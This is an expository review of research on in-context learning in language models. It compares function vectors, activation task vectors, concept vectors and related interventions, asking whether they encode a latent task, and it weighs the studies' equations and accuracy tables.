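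The later layers evidently do not rebuild much of the demonstrated task, even though they can still attend to the demonstrations. But both competing tasks were demonstrated clearly, so the task, posterior and trigger readings all predict the same result. A vector from a single ambiguous demonstration would distinguish these readings better. It would also help to know what the model answered in the remaining 22% of the list trials, since answering with the last item would mean that the demonstrations still had some influence.

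### Building a function vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues first tried a cruder version of this idea. They averaged GPT-J's hidden state at the final token over many antonym prompts, then added the average at layer 12 to a run without demonstrations. The model produced the correct antonym in 24.3% of cases. To get a stronger effect, they looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task to the final token.

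For antonyms, they used 100 prompts with ten demonstrations each, keeping only prompts that GPT-J answers correctly. For each of the model's 448 heads, they averaged the output at the final token:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j} = \frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p \in P_t} a_{\ell j}(p)$$

Here $t$ is the task, $P_t$ is its set of prompts, and $a_{\ell j}(p)$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on prompt $p$.

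They then spoiled some prompts by shuffling the answers, as in "hot → small, big → dark, clean →", so that the pairs no longer showed a consistent relation. On each spoiled prompt $\tilde p$ they replaced the output of one head with its antonym average and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose. They call this the head's causal indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j} \mid \tilde p) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

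If "dirty" has a probability of 0.10 on the shuffled prompt and 0.13 after the replacement (invented numbers), the head's effect is 0.03. Todd and colleagues averaged the effect of every head over 25 shuffled prompts for each of 18 tasks, which takes about 200,000 runs of the model. The ten heads with the largest averages sit mostly in the early-middle layers, and from the final token they attend mainly to the answers in the demonstrations. Their summed averages are the function vector:

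$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in \mathcal{H}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}, \qquad h'_9 = h_9 + v_t$$

$\mathcal{H}$ is the set of ten heads. The second equation adds the vector to the final token's state at layer 9, about a third of the way through GPT-J. All tasks use the same ten heads, so the antonym and French vectors differ only in those heads' outputs.

Todd and colleagues averaged accuracy over six tasks: antonyms, capital letters, capital cities, translation into French, past tenses and plurals. Without demonstrations, adding the function vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5%. Adding the averaged state instead raised it to only 9.5%. In Llama 2 70B, the function vector raised accuracy from 8.2% to 83.8%. On 34 other tasks, accuracy with the vector was 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2 70B.

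These figures cover only queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations, so they measure how much of the model's ICL ability the vector recovers. Results on all queries were similar. On prompts with shuffled answers, the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 39.1% to 90.8%. This is an easier test because the shuffled answers still show what kind of word to produce. The vector also works in other templates and in running text, which matters for the invariance test.

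The 57.5% for GPT-J is lower than Hendel and colleagues' 80 to 90%, but the two numbers come from different prompts and tasks. Hendel and colleagues' procedure also has an advantage because it replaces the whole state at the arrow, whereas Todd and colleagues add to a state that the model computed without information about the task.

### More than a list of likely answers

A function vector might only raise the probability of certain words. For example, a vector from country–capital prompts could raise the scores of "Paris", "Rome" and "London", and the model's association between France and Paris would then determine the answer. This would be evidence against the vector representing the task. Todd and colleagues give several arguments against this explanation, some stronger than others.

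In older work on word embeddings, adding a fixed offset to one word's vector could produce the vector of a related word. No fixed offset $v$ can do this for antonyms. If $w$ and $w'$ are the embeddings of "big" and "small", the offset must satisfy both $w + v = w'$ and $w' + v = w$. Adding the equations gives $v = 0$, so the two words would have the same embedding. Since one antonym vector turns "big" into "small" and "small" into "big", later layers must do something other than add an offset to a word's embedding.

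Function vectors work best when inserted in early and middle layers and have almost no effect in late ones. This supports the view that they don't directly raise the scores of certain words, since a vector that did so should work at least as well near the output. The result doesn't favour the trigger reading over the other two, however, because a variable that layers 10 to 20 use would also have no effect if inserted at layer 25.

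Todd and colleagues also passed the function vectors straight to the model's output stage to see which words scored highest. The vector for capital cities gave "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris". The antonym vector gave "lesser", "counterpart" and "negate", which describe opposition but don't answer most queries. Hendel and colleagues did the same with their vectors. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, the top words included "English" and "translate", although neither appeared in the prompts. In GPT-J, the top words for the same task included "other", "name" and "true", so the top words don't make the task clear in every model.

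Todd and colleagues tested whether the favoured words account for the effect by optimising two substitute vectors. One matched the function vector's scores on its top 100 words, and the other matched its scores on the whole vocabulary of about 50,000. They used each substitute as a function vector in GPT-J without demonstrations.

| Task | Function vector | Top 100 words matched | All words matched |
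|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capital letter | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital city | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The middle column is strong evidence that the favoured words are not enough to reproduce the effect, at least for antonyms, capital letters and French. Capital cities are the exception, because a list of city names recovers much of it. The last column is harder to interpret. A vector in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, so 50,000 word scores should nearly determine it, and a vector that matched them perfectly would probably be close to the original. If so, the good results for antonyms and French are unsurprising, and the poor ones elsewhere may come from small errors in the match.

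Function vectors also combine to some extent. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", a model could copy the first item, name the first country's capital (Rome), copy the last item, or name the last country's capital (Paris). Todd and colleagues extracted vectors for the first three tasks and built the fourth from them:

$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}}$$

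In GPT-J, the composed vector scored 60% on naming the last country's capital, compared with 15% for the vector extracted from demonstrations of that task and 32% for in-context learning (ICL) with ten demonstrations. On capitalising the last word, the composed vector scored 76%, the extracted vector 64% and ICL 91%. The composed vector did poorly on other tasks, scoring 6% on translating the last word into French and 7% on giving its antonym.

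When composition works, it suggests that the vector has separate parts for choosing an item and for transforming it, which a latent task that was only a label, such as "task 17", would not have. The composed vector also isn't a posterior over the three original tasks, because its weights are 1, 1 and −1, and a probability can't be negative. The result for capitals also complicates the sufficiency test, because a vector that performs better than the demonstrations cannot simply be a copy of what the model inferred from them.

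### Layers, heads and tokens

Several choices in these procedures are rules of thumb. Todd and colleagues used ten heads in GPT-J because accuracy stopped rising much after that on most tasks, though more heads helped on some. They used 20 heads in Llama 2 7B and 100 in Llama 2 70B, about 2% of each model's heads. They added the vector only at the last token of the prompt when the answer was one word, and at each generated token as well when the model continued in ordinary text.

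In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) tested how well such choices work on other kinds of task. Using Llama 2-Chat 7B, they compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which come from the differences between a model's activations on contrasting examples, such as toxic sentences and their harmless versions. In-context vectors are added at every layer, with an adjustable strength.

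Function vectors did better on all the tasks with precise answers, including antonyms, synonyms and capital cities. In-context vectors did better at making text less toxic and at continuing negative sentences in a positive tone. On the tone task, function vectors moved the model in the wrong direction. The comparison favours in-context vectors somewhat, because Brumley and colleagues tuned the strength of in-context vectors for each task but kept function vectors at a fixed strength. Too much strength made the model's text repetitive.

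Function vectors worked well on tasks where the top 20 heads had large indirect effects and badly where those effects were small. One would expect this if the procedure finds the task only when a few heads transport it. Adding the function vector at two middle layers instead of one improved performance on the style tasks by up to 21% but worsened it on antonyms and capitals. A failed sufficiency test on tone or toxicity may therefore reflect the choice of heads and layers more than the absence of a latent task.

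*Implicit In-Context Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a much broader intervention, I2CL. It runs the model on each demonstration separately, averages each layer's attention and MLP outputs at the last token across demonstrations, and mixes these averages into every layer at every token position of the query. Four numbers per layer set the proportions, and Li and colleagues fitted them to the demonstrations' labels by gradient descent, adding noise to make them more robust. On nine text classification tasks, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1% without demonstrations or a vector, 66.2% with Hendel and colleagues' vector, 64.4% with in-context vectors, 75.1% with I2CL and 76.4% with the demonstrations in the prompt.

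The model processes each demonstration separately when computing the averages for I2CL. An average does not record how many demonstrations went into it, so it cannot be a posterior. I2CL's high accuracy may depend heavily on the fitted numbers. Kwon and colleagues ran I2CL with default values instead of fitted ones, and it raised LLaMA-2-13B's average accuracy on eight classification tasks from 59.2% to only 60.4%. The two experiments used different models, but the gap suggests that much of I2CL's success comes from a small amount of training rather than from the vectors.

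### Comparing whole sets of answer probabilities

The sufficiency test needs a measure that covers minority answers as well as the top one, and Kwon and colleagues proposed one in May 2026. They compare the model's answer probabilities under ICL, $P_{\text{icl}}$, with its probabilities when it has the vector but no demonstrations, $P_{\text{tv}}$:

$$d_{\text{NTP}}(f; Z) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{icl}}(\cdot \mid x, Z)\,\|\,P_{\text{tv}}(\cdot \mid x, f(Z))\big)\Big]$$

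$Z$ is the set of demonstrations and $f$ is the method that turns them into a vector. The measure averages the KL divergence over queries $x$, and lower is better. Kwon and colleagues calculate it over the possible labels of a classification task, such as "positive" and "negative". The measure doesn't require correct labels for the test queries, because it uses the model's own ICL predictions as the reference.

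In the invented example for "clean", the averaged prediction after the single demonstration "hot → cold" gave "dirty" 0.590, "tidy" 0.050 and "propre" 0.028. Rescaled to sum to one, these are 0.883, 0.075 and 0.042. Suppose that a vector encoding only the antonym task gives 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Both distributions rank "dirty" first, so accuracy can't distinguish them, but the divergence between them is 0.12 nats. A vector that encoded the posterior correctly would have a divergence of zero. After the second demonstration, the divergence for the antonym-only vector falls to 0.006 nats.

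In real models, Kwon et al. computed the divergence for four extraction methods, including those of Hendel et al., Todd et al. and Li et al. They used four classification datasets, two models and 20 random sets of 30 demonstrations. Within each method, sets with lower divergence generally gave higher accuracy, and most correlations were stronger than 0.6 in absolute value. Divergence is therefore a useful guide for engineers who want accurate vectors. Cases that don't follow this pattern are more interesting for testing the latent task, and they should be more common with one or two demonstrations than with 30.

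Kwon and colleagues also designed a method to make the divergence small. Let $h_{\text{icl}}(x)$ and $h_{\text{zs}}(x)$ be the final-layer states for query $x$ with and without demonstrations. Adding the difference between them to $h_{\text{zs}}(x)$ would reproduce the ICL prediction exactly. Their Linear Task Vector (LTV) estimates this difference from $h_{\text{zs}}(x)$ by ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients:

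$$W^\star = \arg\min_W \sum_{j=1}^{N} \big\| h_{\text{icl}}(x_j) - h_{\text{zs}}(x_j) - W h_{\text{zs}}(x_j) \big\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|_F^2, \qquad v = W^\star h_{\text{zs}}(x)$$

The regression uses $N = 256$ unlabelled queries, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The table gives average accuracy on eight classification datasets.

| Method | LLaMA-2-13B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 59.2% | 63.5% |
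| Function vector | 60.0% | 66.8% |
| I2CL with default numbers | 60.4% | 66.4% |
| Activation task vector | 69.4% | 70.8% |
| LTV | 79.5% | 75.5% |
| ICL with 30 demonstrations | 83.0% | 82.7% |

The function vector barely helps on these tasks, though it has a large effect on antonyms and capitals. LTV comes much closer to ICL and had the lowest divergence on every dataset in LLaMA-3.1-8B. But it is a poor candidate for the latent task, since its vector is different for every query. The matrix $W^\star$ is the part that depends only on the demonstrations and the training queries. LTV also acts on the final layer, after the model has finished all the computation that a task variable could influence.

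An experiment on transfer between models suggests that LTV passes on answers as well as the task. When Kwon and colleagues applied vectors from Qwen-2.5-72B to Qwen-2.5-7B, the smaller model's average rose from 73.6% with its own vectors to 80.0%, almost exactly the larger model's score with LTV. On Subj, a dataset of subjective and objective sentences, the smaller model reached 90.2%, although its own ICL accuracy is only 76.0%. It probably could not have improved on that by so much if the vectors had conveyed only the task.

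A small divergence is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a vector encodes the model's belief. The experimenter also has to make sure that the vector doesn't depend on the query and enters the model before the layers that apply the task.

### One vector as one demonstration

In *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) conjecture that an inserted vector acts like one demonstration, formed as a weighted sum of the original demonstrations. The conjecture is meant to explain why a single vector works and when it should fail.

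The argument starts from a simplified transformer with linear attention, which leaves out the softmax of ordinary attention. The tasks are linear maps $y = Wx$, with a new random matrix $W$ for each prompt. From $n$ demonstrations, one layer of such a model can form the estimate

$$\hat W \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top$$

and answer the query with $\hat W x$. Dong and colleagues added a blank token between each $x_i$ and $y_i$ to play the part of the arrow. They proved that training then has critical points, settings of the parameters where the gradient vanishes, at which the state at each arrow contains the weighted sums $\sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and $\sum_i \beta_i y_i$. The weights of the models they trained matched this structure closely.

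If someone copies that state into a prompt with only a query, the model has a single pair to learn from, $x_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and $y_{\text{tv}} = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$. Its estimate becomes $\hat W \propto y_{\text{tv}} x_{\text{tv}}^\top$, a rank-one matrix that sends every input to a multiple of $y_{\text{tv}}$.

A rank-one matrix $\hat W$ can't swap two different vectors unless one is the negative of the other. Suppose that $\hat W x = y$ and $\hat W y = x$, with neither vector zero. Both outputs are multiples of $y_{\text{tv}}$, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $\hat W$ again gives $x = \hat W y = c\hat W x = c^2 x$, so $c$ is either 1, which means $\hat W$ just copies $x$, or −1, which means it negates $x$.

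This gives a prediction that others had not tested. ICL should be able to do a task that combines a mapping with its inverse, but a single vector should not. An example is the prompt "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the right answer is always clear from the input. Dong and colleagues tried such two-way tasks on Llama-7B with ten demonstrations.

| Two-way task | ICL | One vector |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 100% | 55% |
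| Present tense and "-ing" form | 80% | 41% |
| Singular and plural | 76% | 51% |
| English and French | 54% | 35% |
| Copying a letter | 100% | 98% |
| Antonyms of adjectives | 83% | 73% |

The case task gives the clearest result, because ICL is perfect there and the vector scores 91% for upper case alone and 99% for lower case alone. In the two-way version, the vector produced the right letter, but it could be upper or lower case. The English and French task is less informative because ICL also does badly on it. Copying and antonyms fit the two exceptions, if antonyms are roughly each other's negatives inside the model.

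Taken literally, though, the rank-one argument predicts far too many failures. A matrix that sends every input to a multiple of one vector can't map France to Paris and Italy to Rome, or copy two letters whose vectors point in different directions. Yet Llama-7B does these one-way tasks well with a single vector. Its later layers are nonlinear and already contain the facts about capitals, so the vector doesn't need to supply the whole mapping. Matrix rank alone therefore can't explain the vector's limits on two-way tasks.

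The same failures also have a Bayesian explanation. If the model treats the mixed prompt as evidence for two tasks, "make upper case" and "make lower case", a vector that gave them equal weight would produce the right letter in the wrong case about half the time. With the full prompt, later heads can attend to the demonstrations, where lower-case inputs have upper-case answers. Antonyms and copying would be exceptions because each is a single relation in both directions. Dong and colleagues' results do not distinguish this explanation from their own. Testing whether the probabilities of "D" and "d" follow the proportions of the two kinds of demonstration could do so.

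In language models, a vector is only roughly comparable to a single demonstration. In Llama-13B, one vector made from ten demonstrations gave an average accuracy of 72.3% over five groups of tasks with no demonstrations in the prompt, close to the 72.9% from two real demonstrations without a vector. On grammatical tasks such as tenses and plurals, the vector reached 85.2%, compared with 56.2% for one real demonstration. A weighted sum of ten examples may well be a better demonstration than any one of them, so these results are compatible with a loose form of the conjecture.

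As a remedy, Dong and colleagues propose putting a different vector at every arrow of a prompt that also contains a few demonstrations. With four demonstrations, average accuracy was 81.5% without vectors, 84.7% with one vector at the last arrow, and 85.6% with a vector at all five arrows. On the two-way tasks, the figures were 67.2%, 70.4% and 72.5%. Five vectors do improve on one, but only slightly, and each vector comes from its own prompt with ten demonstrations, so using five also draws on more examples. If the rank of the estimate were the main obstacle, five vectors would probably help the two-way tasks more than this.

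Their theory also raises the question of why models would form such vectors at all. The linear models were equally accurate on prompts with and without arrow tokens, so the sums at the arrows did not improve accuracy. The sums helped only when training deleted random tokens, because they then served as spare copies of demonstrations that might be deleted. On this account, the vector is a redundant summary, and a model could do ICL equally well without it.

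### Vectors in models trained from scratch

In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2 models on synthetic tasks to study when such vectors appear. In the main one, each prompt has its own hidden weights $w$, which are the latent task, and the model sees inputs $x_i$ with answers $w^\top x_i$. The researchers tested for a vector by copying a state from a prompt with demonstrations into one with only a marker token and a query.

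In a model with three layers and inputs of six numbers, the copied state reduced the mean squared error to about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random guessing. Full ICL did slightly better. The state worked best when it came from the second layer, where states clustered by task, though the clusters overlapped considerably.

Whether the vector appeared depended on the prompt format. It appeared when each answer directly followed its input and the prompt began with a marker. When Yang and colleagues put an arrow-like token between input and answer, as Hendel and colleagues did, they found no evidence of a vector. Dong and colleagues found the opposite in linear models, where the vectors form at the arrow tokens. This may be because their models could attend in both directions and had explicit position codes, while Yang and colleagues' models had neither. Yang and colleagues suggest that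 pretrained models use the ordinary meaning of an arrow as a cue to summarise the task. A small model trained only on number sequences has not learned that meaning.

Yang and colleagues found that task vectors were clearest in models with three to five layers and weakened with more layers. In models with eight layers, ICL worked well, but a copied state did almost no better than guessing. In some settings, the vector was most distinct at around the fourth demonstration, just before ICL stopped improving, and weakened with further demonstrations. The models seem to spread the task over several layers and positions, so if they track a posterior, they do not keep it in a single state.

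The eight-layer result is the clearest example of ICL working well while the vector fails the sufficiency test. It shows that ICL doesn't have to work by compressing the demonstrations into one vector, at least in small models on numerical tasks.

Training can force a model to form the vector. Yang and colleagues added a second term to the usual loss:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Big[\ell\big(M(P_i),\, f(x_{i+1})\big) + \ell\big(M([z, x_{\text{test}}]; \tau_i),\, f(x_{\text{test}})\big)\Big]$$

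Here $f$ is the task that generated the prompt. The first term trains the model $M$ to predict the next answer from a prompt $P_i$ with $i$ demonstrations. The second trains it to answer a separate query $x_{\text{test}}$ given only the marker $z$ and the state $\tau_i$ from a chosen layer after the $i$-th demonstration. With this loss, eight-layer models did about as well with the vector as with full demonstrations, unless the chosen layer was an early one, and their ICL accuracy stayed about the same.

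These models also matched or outperformed ordinary ones on unfamiliar prompts. The advantage was slight when Yang and colleagues replaced linear functions with quadratic ones, and clearer when the task changed partway through the prompt. The extra loss improved accuracy even on ordinary prompts for GINC, the synthetic text of Xie and colleagues, and for a second artificial language, though each training document in those experiments also came with a few extra tokens from the same source. Mittal and colleagues found no such benefit from their bottleneck, but it blocked the query's access to the demonstrations, which the extra loss does not do.

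### Negation and the limits of easy tasks

Most of the tasks so far have one-word answers that depend on one input word. Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, tested two tasks that depend on sentence structure. One was to find the negation word, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often". The other was to find the negation's scope, the part of the sentence it affects. They asked for the scope in several formats, including the full phrase, square brackets around it, and its last word, here "often".

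One study tested function vectors and activation task vectors in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, counting only sentences that the model handled correctly with ten demonstrations. The vectors brought accuracy at finding the negation word to about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B. Accuracy at finding the scope of the negation ranged from 0 to 50%, depending on the vector, model and format.

The success on negation words may not require much of a task representation, because the data contained only "not", "no" and "n't", and a vector that made these words more likely would succeed. The experiment has no equivalent of Todd and colleagues' substitute vectors to rule this out. The failure on scope is more informative. Yanaka and Yamamoto suggest that the models may find it hard to recognise a task with several output words, or may not grasp scope well from examples. Long answers can't be the whole explanation,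 because the vectors had little effect in GPT-J even when the answer was only the last word. Another possibility is that these models find the scope by comparing the new sentence with the demonstrations, which they can't do with only a single vector.

The activation task vectors did better than function vectors on scope, and they kept working in late layers, where function vectors failed. Yanaka and Yamamoto point out that Hendel and colleagues' procedure replaces the state, so it can overwrite what earlier layers have computed, while adding a vector can't. But a state from a late layer may already contain the answer to the query it came from, which is why Hendel and colleagues choose an intermediate layer. If that answer was "not", copying the state into another sentence will usually give the right answer, whether or not the state represents the task of finding negations.

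## Testing whether the vector stays the same when the task is presented differently

A language model can infer the antonym task from English pairs such as "hot → cold, big → small", French pairs such as "chaud → froid", multiple-choice questions, or the instruction "Create an opposing term". To test whether the vector stays the same, experimenters extract one from each kind of prompt. They can then measure the angle between the vectors, check whether the same attention heads produce them, and add each vector to the model's activations on a prompt in a different format to see how the model answers.

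The usual measure of the angle between two vectors is cosine similarity, $\cos(u,v) = u \cdot v / (\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated vectors usually have a similarity close to 0. If two antonym vectors also had a similarity close to 0, they would look unrelated, which would be unexpected if both encode the same value of $z$ but possible if they are triggers, which could differ freely between formats.

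### One vector in many contexts

Early evidence favored invariance. Todd and colleagues took function vectors from one prompt template and added them to GPT-J in 20 other templates, which had different text before the demonstrations and different separators between inputs and outputs. Adding the vector raised average accuracy over their six main tasks from 6.2% to 40.0% on prompts without demonstrations, and from 32.3% to 76.2% on prompts with shuffled answers. In both cases, accuracy with the vector was lower than in the original template, and results varied a lot between the new templates.

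The antonym vector also works in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues inserted a query word into a sentence, had GPT-J generate five more tokens with the vector added, and checked whether the antonym appeared. For "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", it appeared in 67.7% of continuations, compared with 0.3% without the vector. For "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", the figures were 52.7% and 2.4%, so the vector often produced an antonym where the sentence required a synonym. The English-to-French vector sometimes made the model translate the word and then the whole sentence.

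All these results come from vectors extracted in a single format, so they show where such a vector can be applied, but not whether demonstrations in another format would produce the same vector. An antonym vector extracted from multiple-choice prompts could point in a quite different direction and still work in many of the same sentences.

### Function vectors and concept vectors

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) directly compared vectors from different formats. They used seven relations, which they call concepts: antonym, synonym, category, cause and effect, translation, past tense and plural. Each relation appeared as English word pairs, French or Spanish word pairs, and English multiple-choice questions. They ran 50 prompts for each combination of relation and format, 1,050 in total, through Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B.

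To build function vectors, they ranked heads by causal effect, as Todd and colleagues did, but averaged the effects over all three formats. They then looked for heads whose outputs depend on the concept and not on the format. For this they used representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience:

1. Run all the prompts and record one head's output at the final token of each.
2. Compute the cosine similarity between the outputs for every pair of prompts, about 550,000 values per head.
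3. Make a second table with a 1 for every pair of prompts that share a concept, whatever their formats, and a 0 for every other pair.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the two tables.

In symbols, the score of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ is

$$\text{Concept-RSA}(a_{\ell j}) = \rho\big(\mathrm{RSM}_{\ell j},\, \mathrm{DM}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{RSM}$ is the table of similarities, $\mathrm{DM}$ is the table of ones and zeros, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. A head scores highly if its outputs for English and French antonym prompts resemble each other more than its outputs for English antonyms and English synonyms. The sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads is the concept vector.

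Function vectors of the same concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, they clustered by type of format, with an average similarity of 0.90 inside a cluster, even though each cluster mixed all the concepts. Concept vectors clustered mainly by concept, although those from prompts in the same type of format still had an average similarity of 0.55. Concept vectors clustered better partly because their heads were chosen for the best clustering, but this choice doesn't affect the result for function vectors. The difference between answering with a letter and answering with a word doesn't explain that result either, because function vectors from multiple-choice prompts that required a word still clustered by format.

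The heads with the largest causal effects are mostly different from the heads with the highest concept scores, though both groups sit in similar layers. The table shows how many heads appear in both rankings and how many would be expected to by chance.

| Model | Heads | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 1 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 6 | 2.0 |
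| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 4 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 1 | 13 | 2.0 |

The two rankings have almost no overlap in their top 20 heads, which include most of those with a noticeable causal effect. Among the top 100, the overlap is about three to seven times what chance would give, so the two properties are somewhat related. But very few heads have measurable causal effects, so the lower part of the causal ranking probably means little.

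### Steering with "salty"

Opiełka and colleagues then tested each vector outside its own format. They gave the model prompts that mixed three demonstrations of one concept with two of English-to-French translation, and tried to steer it towards the first concept. For the query "salty" in one such prompt, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French translation, and 2% to the antonym "sweet". The table shows the tokens whose probability rose most, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

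| Source of the antonym vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English pairs | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
| French pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" presumably begin "sucré" and "doux", which are French antonyms of "salty". The function vector from French pairs therefore encoded both the relation and the language. The vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly encoded the format. Those prompts already end with an opening bracket, so a vector that only promoted the expected next tokens would have favoured letters. This suggests that the vector encodes something broader about how multiple-choice answers look.

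The language signal is also less specific than it looks, since function vectors from Spanish prompts pushed the larger models towards French words almost as strongly as vectors from French prompts did. The vectors may encode "answer in the foreign language", while the translation demonstrations determine which language.

Concept vectors carried the relation between words, while the prompt determined the output language. When Opiełka and colleagues repeated the experiment with Spanish word pairs and Spanish-to-English translation, concept vectors from English antonyms moved the model towards Spanish antonyms, such as "muerto" for "vivo". Across models, the answer probabilities after steering also depended less on the source format with concept vectors than with function vectors. Weak effects could account for part of that consistency, since two vectors that barely change the model's output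 will leave it with similar answers. But they can't explain the "salty" example, where concept vectors from English and French both raised the probability of "sweet" by about 50 points.

Concept vectors have a more serious limitation, which is that they can strengthen a relation already in the prompt but can't introduce one. They had almost no effect when the prompt contained no demonstrations, and replacing the output of a concept head didn't repair a prompt with spoiled demonstrations. Function vectors therefore do well on sufficiency but poorly on invariance, and concept vectors do the reverse. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the model's abstract representation of a relation is largely separate from what drives ICL. If they are right, neither vector is the latent task, because $z$ has to stay the same across presentations and also determine the answer.

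One of their control experiments complicates this conclusion. They took head outputs from prompts in one format and patched them into spoiled prompts in another. Outputs from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 0.23 on English word pairs and 0.12 on French ones, averaged over prompts. The most effective heads were mostly the usual function-vector heads, and never the concept heads. So a head's outputs in two formats can both help the model produce antonyms even when they are nearly orthogonal. Patching from word pairs to multiple choice had a largest effect of only 0.02, perhaps because a multiple-choice question also requires the model to compare the options and convert its choice into a letter.

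### Vectors from instructions

An instruction changes the presentation more than a new template does, because it contains no input-output pairs. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted the function-vector procedure to prompts such as "Create an opposing term", followed by a query. They had Llama-3.1-405B write about 200 short and 200 longer instructions for each task, and kept the five of each length that worked best in the model under study. They then averaged each attention head's output at the final token over 100 correctly answered prompts containing these instructions.

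Ranking the heads also requires uninformative prompts, but an instruction has no answers to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced the instruction with text of similar length and probability under the model. They used random token sequences, fragments of Wikipedia such as "In normal gas exchange", and instructions for other tasks, such as "Provide the plural version". They then ranked the heads and summed the average outputs of the best 20, as with demonstrations.

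Across about 50 tasks, the instruction vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from under 20% to more than 50% in the best models. They worked better in models with post-training, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In three model families, the vector from the post-trained model worked nearly as well in the base model as in the post-trained model itself. The later layers of those base models can evidently use such a vector, even though the models are worse at producing one from an instruction.

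Demonstrations and instructions shared only seven of their 20 best heads in the two Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the two Llama-3.1-8B models, though unrelated rankings would share fewer than one on average. In the shared heads, the average outputs for demonstrations and instructions became more similar in later layers. The best heads for instructions were also moderately useful for building vectors from demonstrations, but the best heads for demonstrations were less useful for building them from instructions. The models seem to use partly shared mechanisms for the two, with additional ones for instructions.

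Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors at the same layer. In most models this gave higher accuracy than either vector alone, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. But adding one of the vectors twice sometimes worked about as well, so some of the gain comes from making a larger change to the activations. It is unclear how much comes from combining different information. The advantage of two different vectors was more consistent when the experimenters chose the best layer for each model, or tested a vector in the setting it didn't come from.

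### Heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They looked for heads whose outputs describe the task in words, by decoding each head's output the way Todd and colleagues decoded function vectors and taking the ten highest-scoring tokens. They counted a head as a lexical task head if, in at least 10% of prompts of a given style, at least one of its ten tokens was on a list of words describing the task. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, some heads produced "opposite" and "reverse" on antonym prompts, and one produced "cities" on prompts about capitals but "companies" on prompts about manufacturers.

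Across 17 tasks, an average of 73% of these heads were the same for demonstrations and instructions. To test whether their outputs also had the same effect, Yang and colleagues averaged the outputs over one style of prompt, scaled them up, and patched them into bare queries such as "Japan:". Averages from demonstrations and from several wordings of the instruction raised accuracy by similar amounts. Averages from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not, even though some of the heads were the same. Patching recovered between 10% and 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task.

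The two papers are compatible because they select heads differently. Davidson and colleagues choose heads by their effect on the answer and find that the selected heads depend on how the task is presented. Yang and colleagues choose heads whose outputs resemble words for the task, which makes agreement between presentations more likely from the start, just as RSA does. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found that these lexical task heads are largely disjoint from the 20 strongest function-vector heads. A model could easily have both a description of the task that is common to many prompts and a set of signals that depend on how the prompt presents it.

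These results are harder to reconcile with those of Opiełka and colleagues, whose format-invariant heads had almost no effect without demonstrations. Lexical task heads do have an effect without them, at least on some tasks. The way the heads were selected may also explain this difference. Opiełka and colleagues looked for heads that distinguish all seven concepts at once, and steered with only one to five of those heads, while Yang and colleagues chose separate heads for each task and patched them at the same time. Checking whether the concept heads are a subset of the lexical ones would help clarify the difference.

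Lexical task heads also change with the evidence in the prompt, which a fixed label would not. In 14 of the 17 tasks, their number or the size of their outputs rose with accuracy as demonstrations were added to the prompt. The pair "Hwasong-6: North Korea" fits both "name the producer" and "name the country". Including it weakened the heads for the producer task and strengthened those for the country task, and the model then answered "Bluesmobile" with "America" instead of "Dodge". This is roughly what the posterior reading predicts, although a larger output is only loosely comparable to a higher probability.

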